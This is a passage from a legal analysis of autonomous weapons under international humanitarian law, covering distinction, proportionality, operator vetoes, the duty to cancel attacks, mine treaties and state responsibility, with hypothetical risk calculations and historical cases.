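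Programmed doubt works only for uncertainty that the weapon can detect. The returned truck raises no doubt if all the weapon's information still matches the profile. The system would need another source, such as a person watching who used the truck, and a way to act on the new information. The ICRC's limit is therefore safer for a weapon that nobody can correct. The permissive reading is more persuasive when little time passes before the strike or someone can still update the weapon.

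The ICRC's limit does not fully remove the problem. The American Stryker armoured vehicle comes in both troop-carrying and ambulance versions, and the law protects ambulances. A tank crew can also surrender. The commander still has to consider what else may match the profile and whether destroying the object will still offer a definite military advantage.

Distinction can therefore restrict autonomous weapons severely without banning them all. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) concludes that the principle limits when, where and how armies may use these weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The ICRC's proposal is compatible with this conclusion because many weapons that target military equipment would remain lawful under it.

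### How many mistakes are too many?

No treaty sets a maximum error rate. The United States considers how often a system mislabels civilian objects as military, how urgent the decision is, and whether other information supports the label when judging whether it is reasonable to rely on the system. Relying on a system that is rarely wrong may be reasonable in combat if intelligence reports agree with it. An immediate strike would not be reasonable if the system is often wrong, the evidence contradicts it, and there is time to check.

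Standards may tighten as weapons improve. Schmitt and Thurnher note that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today. But they compare machines with reasonable human attackers and do not require perfection.

That comparison is difficult in practice because there are few statistics on human targeting errors. Bo makes this point in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate than people. States have not agreed on how much error to tolerate, and Bo asks whether a rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon indiscriminate in itself. A test score also comes from a particular sample of data and may not predict how the weapon will perform somewhere new.

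A single error rate cannot show whether an attack respects distinction. In a hypothetical example, an autonomous weapon searches an area containing 20 military vehicles and 200 similar civilian ones. It detects 95% of the military vehicles and mislabels 1% of the civilian ones as military, so on average it makes 19 correct strikes and 2 wrong ones. An operator can veto each strike but may not catch every mistake.

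| Veto | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes, on average | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 2 | 9.5% | 87% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 19 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 18% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 19 | 1.2 | 5.9% | 70% |

These figures assume that the weapon examines each vehicle once, strikes everything it labels military unless the operator objects, and always hits. They also assume that its errors are independent, that no vehicle changes status, and that the operator never vetoes a correct strike. If she wrongly vetoed 10% of the correct strikes, about 17 would go ahead instead of 19. It may also be optimistic to assume that she catches 90% of the mistaken strikes, because a vehicle that the computer mislabels may also mislead a person looking at the same image.

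With no veto, the attack would be indiscriminate by the ICRC's troop-carrier example, because the commander should expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The same is probably true if the veto catches only 40% of the errors. Even the better veto leaves almost a one-in-five chance of a wrong strike, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that every possible strike be lawful. On the American approach, that risk might be acceptable if the need was urgent and no safer option was available. The commander would also have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

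The number of wrong strikes depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area as well as on the weapon's accuracy. With 2,000 civilian vehicles instead of 200, the same weapon without a veto would make 20 wrong strikes on average, more than its 19 correct ones, while with no civilian vehicles it would make no wrong strikes of this kind. A longer search can also add wrong strikes. If the weapon examined each of the 200 civilian vehicles ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, it would strike about 19 of them. The errors would probably not be independent, since a truck that looks civilian once is likely to look civilian again, but a long search still gives the weapon more chances to make an error.

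If a vehicle's status changes after activation, the weapon can make mistakes that are not included in the 1%. Suppose that four of the 20 military vehicles are requisitioned trucks, and that they are returned to their owners after activation. The weapon still detects them 95% of the time, so without a veto it makes an average of 3.8 more wrong strikes, for a total of 5.8, and only 15.2 correct ones. The operator could prevent the extra mistakes only if someone told her about the return, because the trucks would look the same as before.

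## How is proportionality judged when intervention may fail?

A weapon can strike the military vehicle its user intended and still kill civilians standing next to it. The rule of distinction does not forbid such a strike, but the rule of proportionality, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I, forbids it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the protocol treats a disproportionate attack as one kind of indiscriminate attack.

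### The two sides of the comparison

Gillard (2018) explains that civilian harm is incidental only if it happens during an attack on a military objective. When an operator's veto fails, the main legal problem is distinction if the weapon hits a bus that it misidentified as a tank, and proportionality if it hits a real tank while a bus is passing.

Delayed harm counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, such as illness after an attack on a power station stops water purification. The advantage must be more directly linked to the attack. It must also be military, so political gains and lower civilian morale do not count, and it cannot be speculative.

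The law does not define "excessive", and military manuals mostly illustrate it with obvious cases. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of experts, collects some of them. Bombarding a village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, while bombing an ammunition dump next to a field where a farmer is ploughing is not. The experts noted that people with military experience may react very differently to the same scenario when it falls between these extremes. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* calls proportionality an "absolute ceiling" on expected civilian harm, but how much harm is permitted depends on the military advantage.

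Proportionality is usually judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded before the attack. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Gillard adds that an attacker who has better information than such a person must use it.

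A bad outcome therefore does not by itself prove a breach. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes 15. The attack is lawful if five deaths were not excessive relative to the anticipated advantage. An attack that the commander should have expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if, by luck, nobody dies.

### Counting on a veto

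A commander may accept a risk to civilians because an operator is supposed to stop the strike if they appear. The treaty does not mention this kind of reliance, but lawyers have debated a similar kind, in which an attacker expects someone to repair the damage afterwards. Most of the experts at the ICRC meeting thought the assessment should count the harm in full even if repairs were expected, because the attacker might fail to capture the area or might decide against the repairs after the attack. Gillard would take likely repairs into account, but would usually give them little weight because military operations are so unpredictable.

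A veto is a better reason to expect less harm, because it works before anyone is hurt and because an army can test it. But it reduces the expected harm only to the extent that it is likely to work.

In a hypothetical example, an autonomous drone is searching for a rocket launcher in a field beside a road. There is a 30% chance that a minibus carrying ten civilians will be there at the time of the strike, and the blast would kill all ten. The operator can call off the strike if she sees the minibus in time.

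| How often the veto works | Chance that ten civilians die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 3 |
| Four times in ten | 18% | 1.8 |
| Nine times in ten | 3% | 0.3 |

The weapon, the target and the road are the same in each row, but the expected deaths are six times as high with the weaker veto as with the stronger one. If the army's tests show that the veto works four times in ten, a commander who assumes nine in ten has seriously underestimated the harm. A reasonable commander with the same test results would not have made that assumption.

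The commander also needs to know how often the veto works when the minibus is there. A success rate of nine in ten on a quiet test range is a poor guide if a jammer beside the launcher cuts the link just before impact, or if the operator is watching ten drones at once.

### Why lawyers resist the arithmetic

Gillard writes that nobody can quantify either side of the proportionality test precisely, and that the two sides have no common unit. Several experts at the ICRC meeting argued that reducing the assessment to metrics would misrepresent military advantage. Commanders given precise-looking estimates could also be more likely to ignore harm they expect but cannot measure, such as the effect of a power cut on a hospital whose fuel supply is uncertain.

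A further weakness of averages is that different risks can have nearly the same average. In the example, the average is 1.8 deaths, but either nobody in the minibus dies or all ten do. An attack that is almost certain to kill two people has a similar average, but a commander might reasonably judge it differently.

Even so, lawyers already adjust both military advantage and civilian harm for likelihood. In an example from the meeting, a 50% chance that an enemy commander is in a building adds to the advantage of striking it, but less than a confirmed presence would. The experts applied the same reasoning to civilians who might be inside, and Gillard likewise gives less weight to less likely harm. Multiplying by the chance that a veto fails makes this adjustment explicit, but it cannot settle whether the resulting harm is excessive.

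Schmitt and Thurnher think that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian life would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If a commander valued the launcher the same way and applied the limit to the average, the attack would be acceptable with the stronger veto and excessive with the weaker one. Another commander might choose a different limit, but the example shows that the reliability of a veto can decide whether an attack is lawful.

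The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons may be stricter, since it requires every possible strike to be proportionate. Taken literally, this could mean the commander must judge whether killing all ten civilians would be excessive, because a strike with the minibus present is foreseeable. A good veto would make that strike less likely but would not make it lawful. But the ICRC also refers to "expected" harm, so it may not intend to exclude likelihood altogether.

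### Does a possible malfunction count?

The treaty does not specify whether expected harm includes the harm a malfunction might cause. Cluster munitions are a useful precedent, because some of their bomblets fail to explode on impact and kill people later. Gillard counts those deaths if the failures were reasonably foreseeable, and weighs them according to the expected failure rate and how close people live. By the same reasoning, a commander who knows how often vetoes fail or links are lost should include the resulting harm in the proportionality assessment.

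In 2002, the international lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued that only the immediate risk from unexploded cluster bomblets could count in judging proportionality, because nobody can assess the later risk at the time of the attack. His argument would not exclude the risk that a human veto fails within minutes of launch.

The ICRC instead discusses malfunction under the ban on indiscriminate attacks. It says users must understand the risk of error well enough to limit the weapon's effects. The choice of rule matters because proportionality allows a large military advantage to outweigh some risk to civilians, while the ban on indiscriminate attacks does not. There is a good argument for keeping some malfunctions out of the proportionality test. If a drone's guidance fails and it dives into a market, the victims are not bystanders at a strike on a military target, so it is doubtful that their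 deaths are incidental. This argument does not apply to the minibus, since the drone hits its intended target, the launcher.

Expected harm does not include harm from a fault that nobody had reason to foresee. But an army cannot keep its estimate low by avoiding tests, because the standard includes information that it could reasonably have obtained. Experience also makes more harm foreseeable. At the ICRC meeting, experts observed that after the power cuts of the 1990–91 Gulf War, later attackers could no longer call the effects of such cuts hypothetical. Likewise, a commander who knows that the veto failed in several recent attacks cannot call another failure hypothetical.

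### One strike or the whole attack

When they ratified the protocol, ten states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, declared that they would measure advantage from the attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. The United States takes the same view. A common example is the Allied bombing around the Pas de Calais in 1944. The bombing was valuable mainly because it made the Germans expect a landing there instead of in Normandy, so judging its advantage requires considering the Normandy landing too.

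The ICRC insists that the whole attack be a finite event and that its strikes be related, so a commander cannot combine everything an autonomous weapon happens to hit. Drones that hunt radars as part of a raid on an air-defence system would qualify. If a drone finds several unrelated vehicles, the user has to assess each strike separately. Gillard adds that the attacker must assess harm and advantage over the same set of strikes. Otherwise it could weigh the benefits of 20 strikes against the deaths from one.

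The Galić tribunal assessed at least one shelling individually. The shells hit a football tournament with a crowd of about 200, including many children and a significant number of soldiers. The tribunal found that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

A failed handoff creates a problem when strikes depend on one another. Suppose ten drones must destroy ten radars to open a safe route for aircraft, and jamming makes six of them turn back. The other four can no longer open the route, which removes much of the advantage that justified the risk to civilians near their targets. If the operators have also lost contact with those four drones, nobody can call off their strikes.

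Separate attacks present the opposite difficulty, because each may seem acceptable while the total harm grows. An army that made 100 attacks like the one on the launcher should expect about 30 civilian deaths with the stronger veto and 180 with the weaker one. In Kupreškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might be unlawful because of their combined effect. Gillard finds little support for adding up harm this way. She suggests that repeated heavy losses instead raise doubts about whether the attacker took the required precautions.

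### When an assessment goes out of date

The military advantage of destroying a target can fall while a weapon is still searching for it. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. An attack early in the war yields more advantage than one made when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Similarly, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops yields more advantage than destroying one far from the front.

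Expected harm can also rise after activation. Suppose the commander activates the drone at dawn, when there is a 30% chance that the minibus will be beside the launcher. At eight, a nearby market opens and the chance rises to 80%. Expected deaths rise from 0.3 to 0.8 with the stronger veto, but from 1.8 to 4.8 with the weaker one. An outdated assessment is therefore more dangerous when the veto is weaker.

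The experts at the ICRC meeting said that pilots and soldiers who reach a target and find more civilians than expected have to reassess the attack, though they acknowledged that many pilots today never see what they bomb. With an autonomous weapon, the operator may be the only person who can notice the additional civilians, and only if the link and the display give her enough information.

No rule sets how long the commander's assessment remains valid, but the ICRC warns that circumstances are more likely to change in relevant ways when a weapon searches a larger area or for longer. An assessment may therefore remain sound for many hours over empty desert but only briefly near a market. The ICRC would limit the duration, area and number of strikes, and allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

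### Could software make the judgement?

Software can already help with part of the proportionality test. The US military estimates civilian casualties from data such as a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher think an autonomous weapon could make a similar estimate. But in US practice the estimate determines only how senior the officer who approves the attack must be, and that officer still has to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage.

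One proposal is for people to set the maximum acceptable harm for each type of target in advance. An operator could change the limit by radio during the search, and more advanced software might adjust it, for instance by raising it when the weapon finds a group of tanks. If nobody can adjust the limit, it has to be very conservative. A weapon that may lose its link needs an equally conservative limit, because the last setting could remain in force after the situation has changed.

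Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. Software may eventually do it as well as people or better. Heller (2023) also challenges the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The best evidence for this side is how little people can do under fire. Experts at the ICRC meeting described soldiers in an urban ambush who cannot look out of their vehicle to check for civilians. This supports Schmitt and Thurnher's objection that critics ask more of machines than of people.

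Opponents often stress technical limits. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) states that AI cannot currently be programmed to understand and evaluate the endless range of possible situations. Such claims can quickly become outdated, and they do not address Jensen's argument about what future software may do.

A stronger objection is that even very capable software may lack the necessary information. The value of a target depends on the commander's plan, what other units are doing and how the enemy is likely to respond. A drone that has lost its link cannot learn that the plan has changed. The ICRC also objects on legal grounds to delegating such judgements to machines. In a 2023 report on an expert workshop, SIPRI found disagreement over whether the limits on machine decisions are technical or legal, though the participants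 seemed to agree that armies cannot fully automate compliance with the law.

A preset limit avoids part of this dispute, because a person has already decided how much harm is acceptable and the software only checks whether an attack would exceed that amount. The limit could also work after the link fails. Suppose the drone holds fire whenever it detects more than one civilian near the launcher, and it detects the minibus eight times in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the operator's, expected deaths with the weaker veto fall from 1.8 to 0.36, almost as low as with the stronger veto alone. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because smoke or darkness that hides the minibus from the software may also hide it from the operator.

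## Must an operator be able to stop an attack?

No treaty expressly requires that an operator be able to stop every attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I comes closest, because it requires people to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty implies that somebody must have the means to stop the attack.

Suppose a defensive system launches 30 seconds after labelling a track hostile, and the track is an airliner. The operator recognises it by second 20. She can veto the launch, but she has to consult the command post first, so her command arrives at second 32, after the launch.

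### The duty to cancel

Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The airliner meets the first condition.

The clause does not specify who must cancel the attack, whereas the duties to verify targets and choose suitable weapons fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to a commentary cited by the American military lawyer Ford in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, the drafters worded the clause this way because they wanted the duty to reach every commander with authority to cancel, including senior ones, who often have better intelligence than the troops doing the fighting.

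The protocol does not define "apparent". In ordinary usage, a fact is apparent when someone can see that it is true, which takes more than a suspicion. By that meaning, the duty to cancel arises at about second 20, when the operator recognises the airliner, not at second 5, when she first notices something odd. But attackers cannot escape the duty by not looking. The ICRC holds that they must keep gathering information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Ford gives the example of a cruise missile with a video feed and an abort function. Its operator must watch the feed and abort if the balance between civilian harm and military advantage changes significantly.

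Schmitt and Thurnher argue that what is "feasible", or practicable in the circumstances, depends on what a reasonable attacker would do. If a surveillance drone could narrow down the enemy's location before an autonomous weapon is launched, the attacker should normally send the drone first. The attacker need not do so if the drone would probably be shot down while doing little to help identify the target, or if it is needed more elsewhere.

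The word "feasible" appears in the duties to verify targets and choose weapons, but not in the duty to cancel an attack. The ICRC nevertheless describes that duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Without this qualification, a pilot who fired a missile that nobody could recall would break the law if a bus then drove up to the target.

Article 57(1) requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this is a separate, binding duty and is wider than the duties on attacks, since military operations include troop movements before any fighting. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, calls it an obligation of conduct, which means that people must make the required effort but need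 not guarantee the result. Greater risk to civilians requires greater care. In Ford's view, a commander who took care when deploying a weapon but then ignored it while it loitered for months would not meet this standard. The commander of the defensive system likewise has to keep checking whether civil air traffic has changed since activation.

### A duty only for people who can act

When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel extends only to people who have the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. A contribution to a round table published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) takes a similar view of precautions in general, rejecting some states' position that certain precautions apply only above a particular level of command. On that view, even a junior operator with a hold key could have a duty to use it.

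On this reading, weapons that nobody can recall, including many missiles, are not unlawful for that reason alone. Germany has taken a similar position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023). Germany argued that people need not physically control a weapon at all times if they have sufficient assurance that it will behave foreseeably and lawfully. It also considered that a weapon could lawfully deactivate itself if necessary.

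The operator of the defensive system would not have breached the duty to cancel. By second 20 she knew that the track was an airliner, but she had no authority to halt the launch until it was unavoidable. The command post had the authority all along but learned about the airliner too late to use it. It is therefore possible that nobody breached this duty.

That does not make the attack lawful. The commander still had to judge at activation whether the system could comply with distinction and proportionality without a working veto. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly say that commanders who expect to lose contact with a weapon, because it will operate underwater or under heavy jamming, should recognise that launch will probably be the last chance for a human decision.

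Under the British reading, however, the operator of Ford's cruise missile has a duty to watch the video and abort if necessary, while the operator of an otherwise identical missile without a video feed has no such duty. If the law required nothing more, an army could reduce its obligations by buying weapons that are harder to control.

### The ICRC's demand for timely intervention

The ICRC avoids this problem by applying the duty to the weapon's design. It argues that users can cancel attacks when required only if they can monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. In its view, an autonomous weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. It must also have a back-up feature that switches it off once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched.

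Bruun and colleagues found that several states also interpret Article 57 as requiring human involvement in real time. An ICRC commentary from 1987 gives them some support, because it calls for even greater caution when attackers cannot see their target because it is far away or the attack is at night. But greater caution could mean gathering better information before launch, not necessarily having a way to recall the weapon.

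The ICRC proposes these design requirements for a new treaty, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law demands. Its argument about the choice of weapons has a firmer basis, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) already requires all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. The ICRC infers that an attacker may sometimes have to choose a weapon that people can deactivate quickly over one they cannot, or use a non-autonomous weapon if it would allow someone to intervene and prevent civilian harm.

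The veto on the defensive system does not meet the ICRC's design standard, because a halt that arrives two seconds late is not timely. Having the interceptor destroy itself after a miss may protect people on the ground and other aircraft, but it would not protect an airliner that the interceptor hits. A command that aborts the interceptor in flight, like the one Patriot operators have, could save the airliner if it worked quickly enough.

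Whether the commander should have used a different weapon or mode depends on the threat. Against slow drones, requiring an operator to approve each shot may protect the airfield just as well, and if so the commander should use that mode. It may not be feasible against ballistic missiles that would arrive before anyone could approve a shot. The ICRC's argument does not require a commander to choose a defence that fails to stop the threat.

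### McFarland's test of information and influence

McFarland asks only that the people responsible have enough information and influence to meet their legal duties. He distinguishes two kinds of control. Direct control, which he calls "human intervention", means operating the weapon, for example by assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger. Armed forces also exercise wider control through training, weapon reviews, rules of engagement and target vetting.

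Because an autonomous weapon's software takes over part of the operator's role, the responsible person has to manage the risk that the weapon will act contrary to the state's legal obligations, rather than operate it in a particular way. McFarland acknowledges that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of intervention, but points out that autonomy may make intervention harder without making an unlawful result more likely.

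At second 20, the operator of the defensive system has the information she needs but too little influence over the risk. Others, such as her commander, may still have enough. In a hypothetical example, the commander plans to leave the system in automatic mode for a whole night, during which 20 airliners will pass. The computer mistakes one airliner in 2,000 for a missile, and the operator's veto always comes too late. The chance of a wrongful launch that night is then about 1%. Over 100 such nights, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

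Suppose 18 of the 20 flights pass within the same two hours, and the commander requires an operator to approve each shot during that time. If this gives operators enough time to recognise every airliner, only the other two flights are at risk each night. The chance of a wrongful launch falls to 0.1% a night, or about 10% over 100 nights. The veto in automatic mode is as useless as before, but the commander has reduced the risk by controlling when the system uses that mode.

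McFarland's approach explains why states accept missiles that nobody can recall, and it does not make every loss of control acceptable. Its weakness is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A 10% chance of destroying an airliner over 100 nights seems very high, but a commander defending a city from daily missile attacks might accept it. The error rate may also be unknown. McFarland warns that automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for, and tests are least likely to cover those situations. If a commander cannot estimate the risk, the ability to intervene matters more, and McFarland's test comes close to the ICRC's.

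### When the attacker caused the inability

The operator was two seconds late partly because her army required a 10-second consultation. If the commander had let her halt the launch without asking, her command would have arrived in time, at second 22. Stopping the attack was therefore impossible only under an arrangement that the army had chosen and could perhaps have changed.

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that were feasible in that attack, including those that would have been feasible with a different weapon or method. Its examples include a weapon that strikes too fast for its user to intervene and one that makes warning civilians impossible.

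Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, partly agree. They argue that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm civilians less without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. But they compare the harm each weapon is likely to cause, while the ICRC places more weight on whether people can intervene. Schmitt and Thurnher would allow an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall if it is the safer one for civilians.

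So an attacker probably cannot rely on being unable to stop an attack if it could feasibly have avoided that inability when planning. A commander who switches off a working abort function for convenience has no good excuse, but one who faces missiles that arrive within seconds may have no better option than a system that acts too fast for people to intervene.

The consultation rule is a harder case because it can also protect civilians if the command post knows about flights the operator cannot identify. Quéguiner considers a similar problem with targets that appear suddenly and leave little time for checks. Attackers may then use faster procedures based on preset criteria, but these must still leave room for practical precautions. Human Rights Watch found that in the 2003 Iraq war, American assessments of likely civilian harm generally worked well for planned strikes but much less well for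 rushed ones.

It is less clear whether the law applies to decisions made years earlier, when an army designed or bought the weapon. Participants at a workshop described by Bruun and colleagues generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack does not, on its face, cover development. Some nevertheless argued that states must develop weapons that let users cancel an attack. Others thought that built-in safeguards were simply something a commander should consider when choosing a weapon, and that a weapon without them could still be lawful in limited circumstances.

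The difference matters if a commander has only one system and its veto is too slow. Quéguiner argues that armies need not possess the most advanced reconnaissance technology but must use the most effective means reasonably available. By analogy, an army that owns a controllable weapon may have to use it, but Article 57 does not clearly require every army to buy one. The commander can still decide not to attack, or to use the system only where its slow veto poses little danger to civilians.

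### Mines and torpedoes that are out of control

Long before they discussed software, states regulated weapons that nobody could stop. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers torpedoes and naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Amended Protocol II of 1996 includes rules for mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Both treaties specify when certain weapons must become harmless.

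| Weapon | Treaty | When it must become harmless | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | Hague VIII (1907) | At most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it | No figure |
| Anchored contact mine | Hague VIII (1907) | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring | No figure |
| Torpedo | Hague VIII (1907) | When it has missed its target | No figure |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Amended Protocol II (1996) | It must self-destruct within 30 days, with a back-up that deactivates it by day 120 | 10% may fail to self-destruct, and 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days |
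| Scattered anti-vehicle mine | Amended Protocol II (1996) | When it no longer serves its military purpose, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where feasible | No figure |

If an aircraft scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines, the 1996 treaty allows up to 100 to remain dangerous after 30 days and one after 120 days. States that accepted these figures allowed a small number of failures but required a second mechanism in case the first did not work.

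The 1907 convention also requires precautions outside the weapon. Its parties must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If nobody is still watching the mines, the parties must warn shipping of the danger area as soon as military needs permit. A commander who cannot supervise an air-defence system continuously could take a similar precaution by warning civil aircraft to stay away.

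These rules support the ICRC's argument that a weapon should become harmless when its users lose control. The ICRC's proposed back-up feature closely follows the 1996 rule for anti-vehicle mines but is stricter because it leaves out the qualification "where feasible". The treaties also offer some support for McFarland. They allow for cases where people cannot stop a weapon, and they reduce the risk by limiting how long it stays dangerous.

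The same limits probably do not already apply to autonomous weapons. Quéguiner argues that treaties on particular weapons merely apply the protocol's general duties of precaution, but that cannot be true of the 1907 convention, which is 70 years older than the protocol. No one could derive a limit of 30 days or a failure rate of 10% from Article 57 alone. States had to negotiate these figures, which suggests that they would also need to negotiate limits for autonomous weapons.

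The mine rules would also do little to protect the airliner. They limit how long a weapon can remain a threat after its users lose control, but do not give anyone the means to stop its first strike. A one-hour limit is useful for a mine that could drift for months, but not for an interceptor that reaches its target within seconds. For a drone that searches for several hours, a time limit could prevent later strikes even if the operator has lost the link.

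In 1997, most states decided that the 1996 restrictions on anti-personnel mines, including time limits, were not enough and agreed on a complete ban. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons, which must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single object and equipped with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. States have used technical limits for some weapons and bans for others, depending partly on whom the weapon endangers.

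### When people add mistakes

A right to intervene helps civilians only if people use it well. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan occurred because troops mistook civilians for fighters.

In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province saw four people who appeared to be digging on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and one of the people seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves, so the soldiers had assumed they were men.

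Consulting another person does not always prevent such mistakes. In March 2003, two American pilots near Basra saw orange objects on a group of vehicles and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who assured them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided that the objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. The operator of the defensive system could likewise ask the command post about the airliner and receive a confident but wrong answer.

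CNA concludes from such cases that requiring a person to make the final decision to fire will not adequately protect civilians. It would rather judge weapons by how often they hit the wrong people. It suggests that using autonomous weapons might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57 if they make fewer such mistakes than other weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly argue that banning autonomous weapons could put civilians at greater risk by forcing armies to use less discriminating ones.

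The Afghan evidence is a stronger argument against relying on human approval than against giving people a veto. In Kunar, people started an attack that should never have happened. An operator who can only halt an autonomous weapon cannot start a wrongful attack, but she can wrongly stop a lawful one, and in air defence that may let a missile through.

The value of a veto depends on how many mistakes it prevents and how many it adds. Suppose a defensive system labels 1,000 tracks hostile, of which 990 are missiles and 10 are airliners. An operator with enough time stops nine of the launches against airliners but also 2% of those against missiles, so about 20 missiles get through. The veto is clearly worthwhile if those missiles would land in an empty field, but it could cause more deaths than it prevents if they would hit apartment blocks and no other defence stops them.

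CNA's figure also cannot show that a machine would have done better. Misidentification caused about half of the casualties, but the figure doesn't measure how often human decisions were wrong. A machine looking for people with weapons might also have mistaken the girls' sickles for guns. To compare humans and machines fairly, researchers would need to know how often each makes mistakes in similar conditions.

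A February 2010 attack in Uruzgan province shows that human judgement can be dangerous, but also why it matters that people can stop an attack. A drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and described them to troops on the ground as a threat. Imagery analysts had reported seeing children, but the crew did not pass this on. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, but the pilots stopped and reported possible civilian casualties when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties, and might have caused more if the pilots had been unable to stop.

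CNA also concludes that human judgement "remains essential", but it wants people to make more of the important decisions before the moment of firing. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and planned alternatives to heavy weapons. The civilian casualties it caused fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. The force made several changes at once, so the decline does not show how much each one helped. Better preparation also would not have shown the Uruzgan pilots, once they were firing, that there were women in front of them.

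## When is a failed handoff a breach of the law?

Suppose the defensive system that launches after 30 seconds destroys the airliner because the operator's halt command arrived two seconds late. To hold her state responsible, a claimant has to prove that an act or omission was attributable to the state and that it breached one of the state's international obligations. This test comes from the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the United Nations' International Law Commission. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary international law.

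### Whose conduct counts

States act through people, so lawyers need rules for deciding whose conduct counts as the state's own. These rules are usually easy to apply to armed forces. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that a commander is an organ of the state, so the state is responsible for the commander's actions even if they exceeded orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces. The mistake is therefore attributable to the state whether it was made by the operator, her commander or the officer who required her to consult the command post.

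The weapon's autonomy does not break this link. In Pacholska's view, the conduct to judge is the commander's decision to use the weapon, so nobody has to treat the computer as a soldier.

Attribution to the state is harder if a private company made the decisive error. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a private programmer's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the programmer, or later adopted the conduct as its own. Otherwise, the state may still be responsible for its own omission, such as failing to review the weapon properly.

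### Does a state answer for an honest mistake?

A breach is usually harder to establish. State responsibility has no general requirement of fault, so whether intent matters depends on the rule in question. An army can breach the law by failing to take feasible precautions, or by launching an attack it should expect to be disproportionate, even if it does not want to hurt civilians. The dispute over intent is mainly about the rule of distinction. Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and it is debatable whether an airliner's passengers are the object of an attack by people who believe they are shooting at a missile.

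Some scholars argue that intent is irrelevant. The protocol makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a separate and graver breach, which suggests that the basic rule does not already require intent. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* also takes an objective view, noting that mistake is not on the International Law Commission's list of circumstances that excuse a breach. This is a good argument against accepting mistake as an excuse, but it does not settle whether the rule of distinction prohibits only deliberate attacks. If it does, a court must consider what the attackers intended before it can find a breach.

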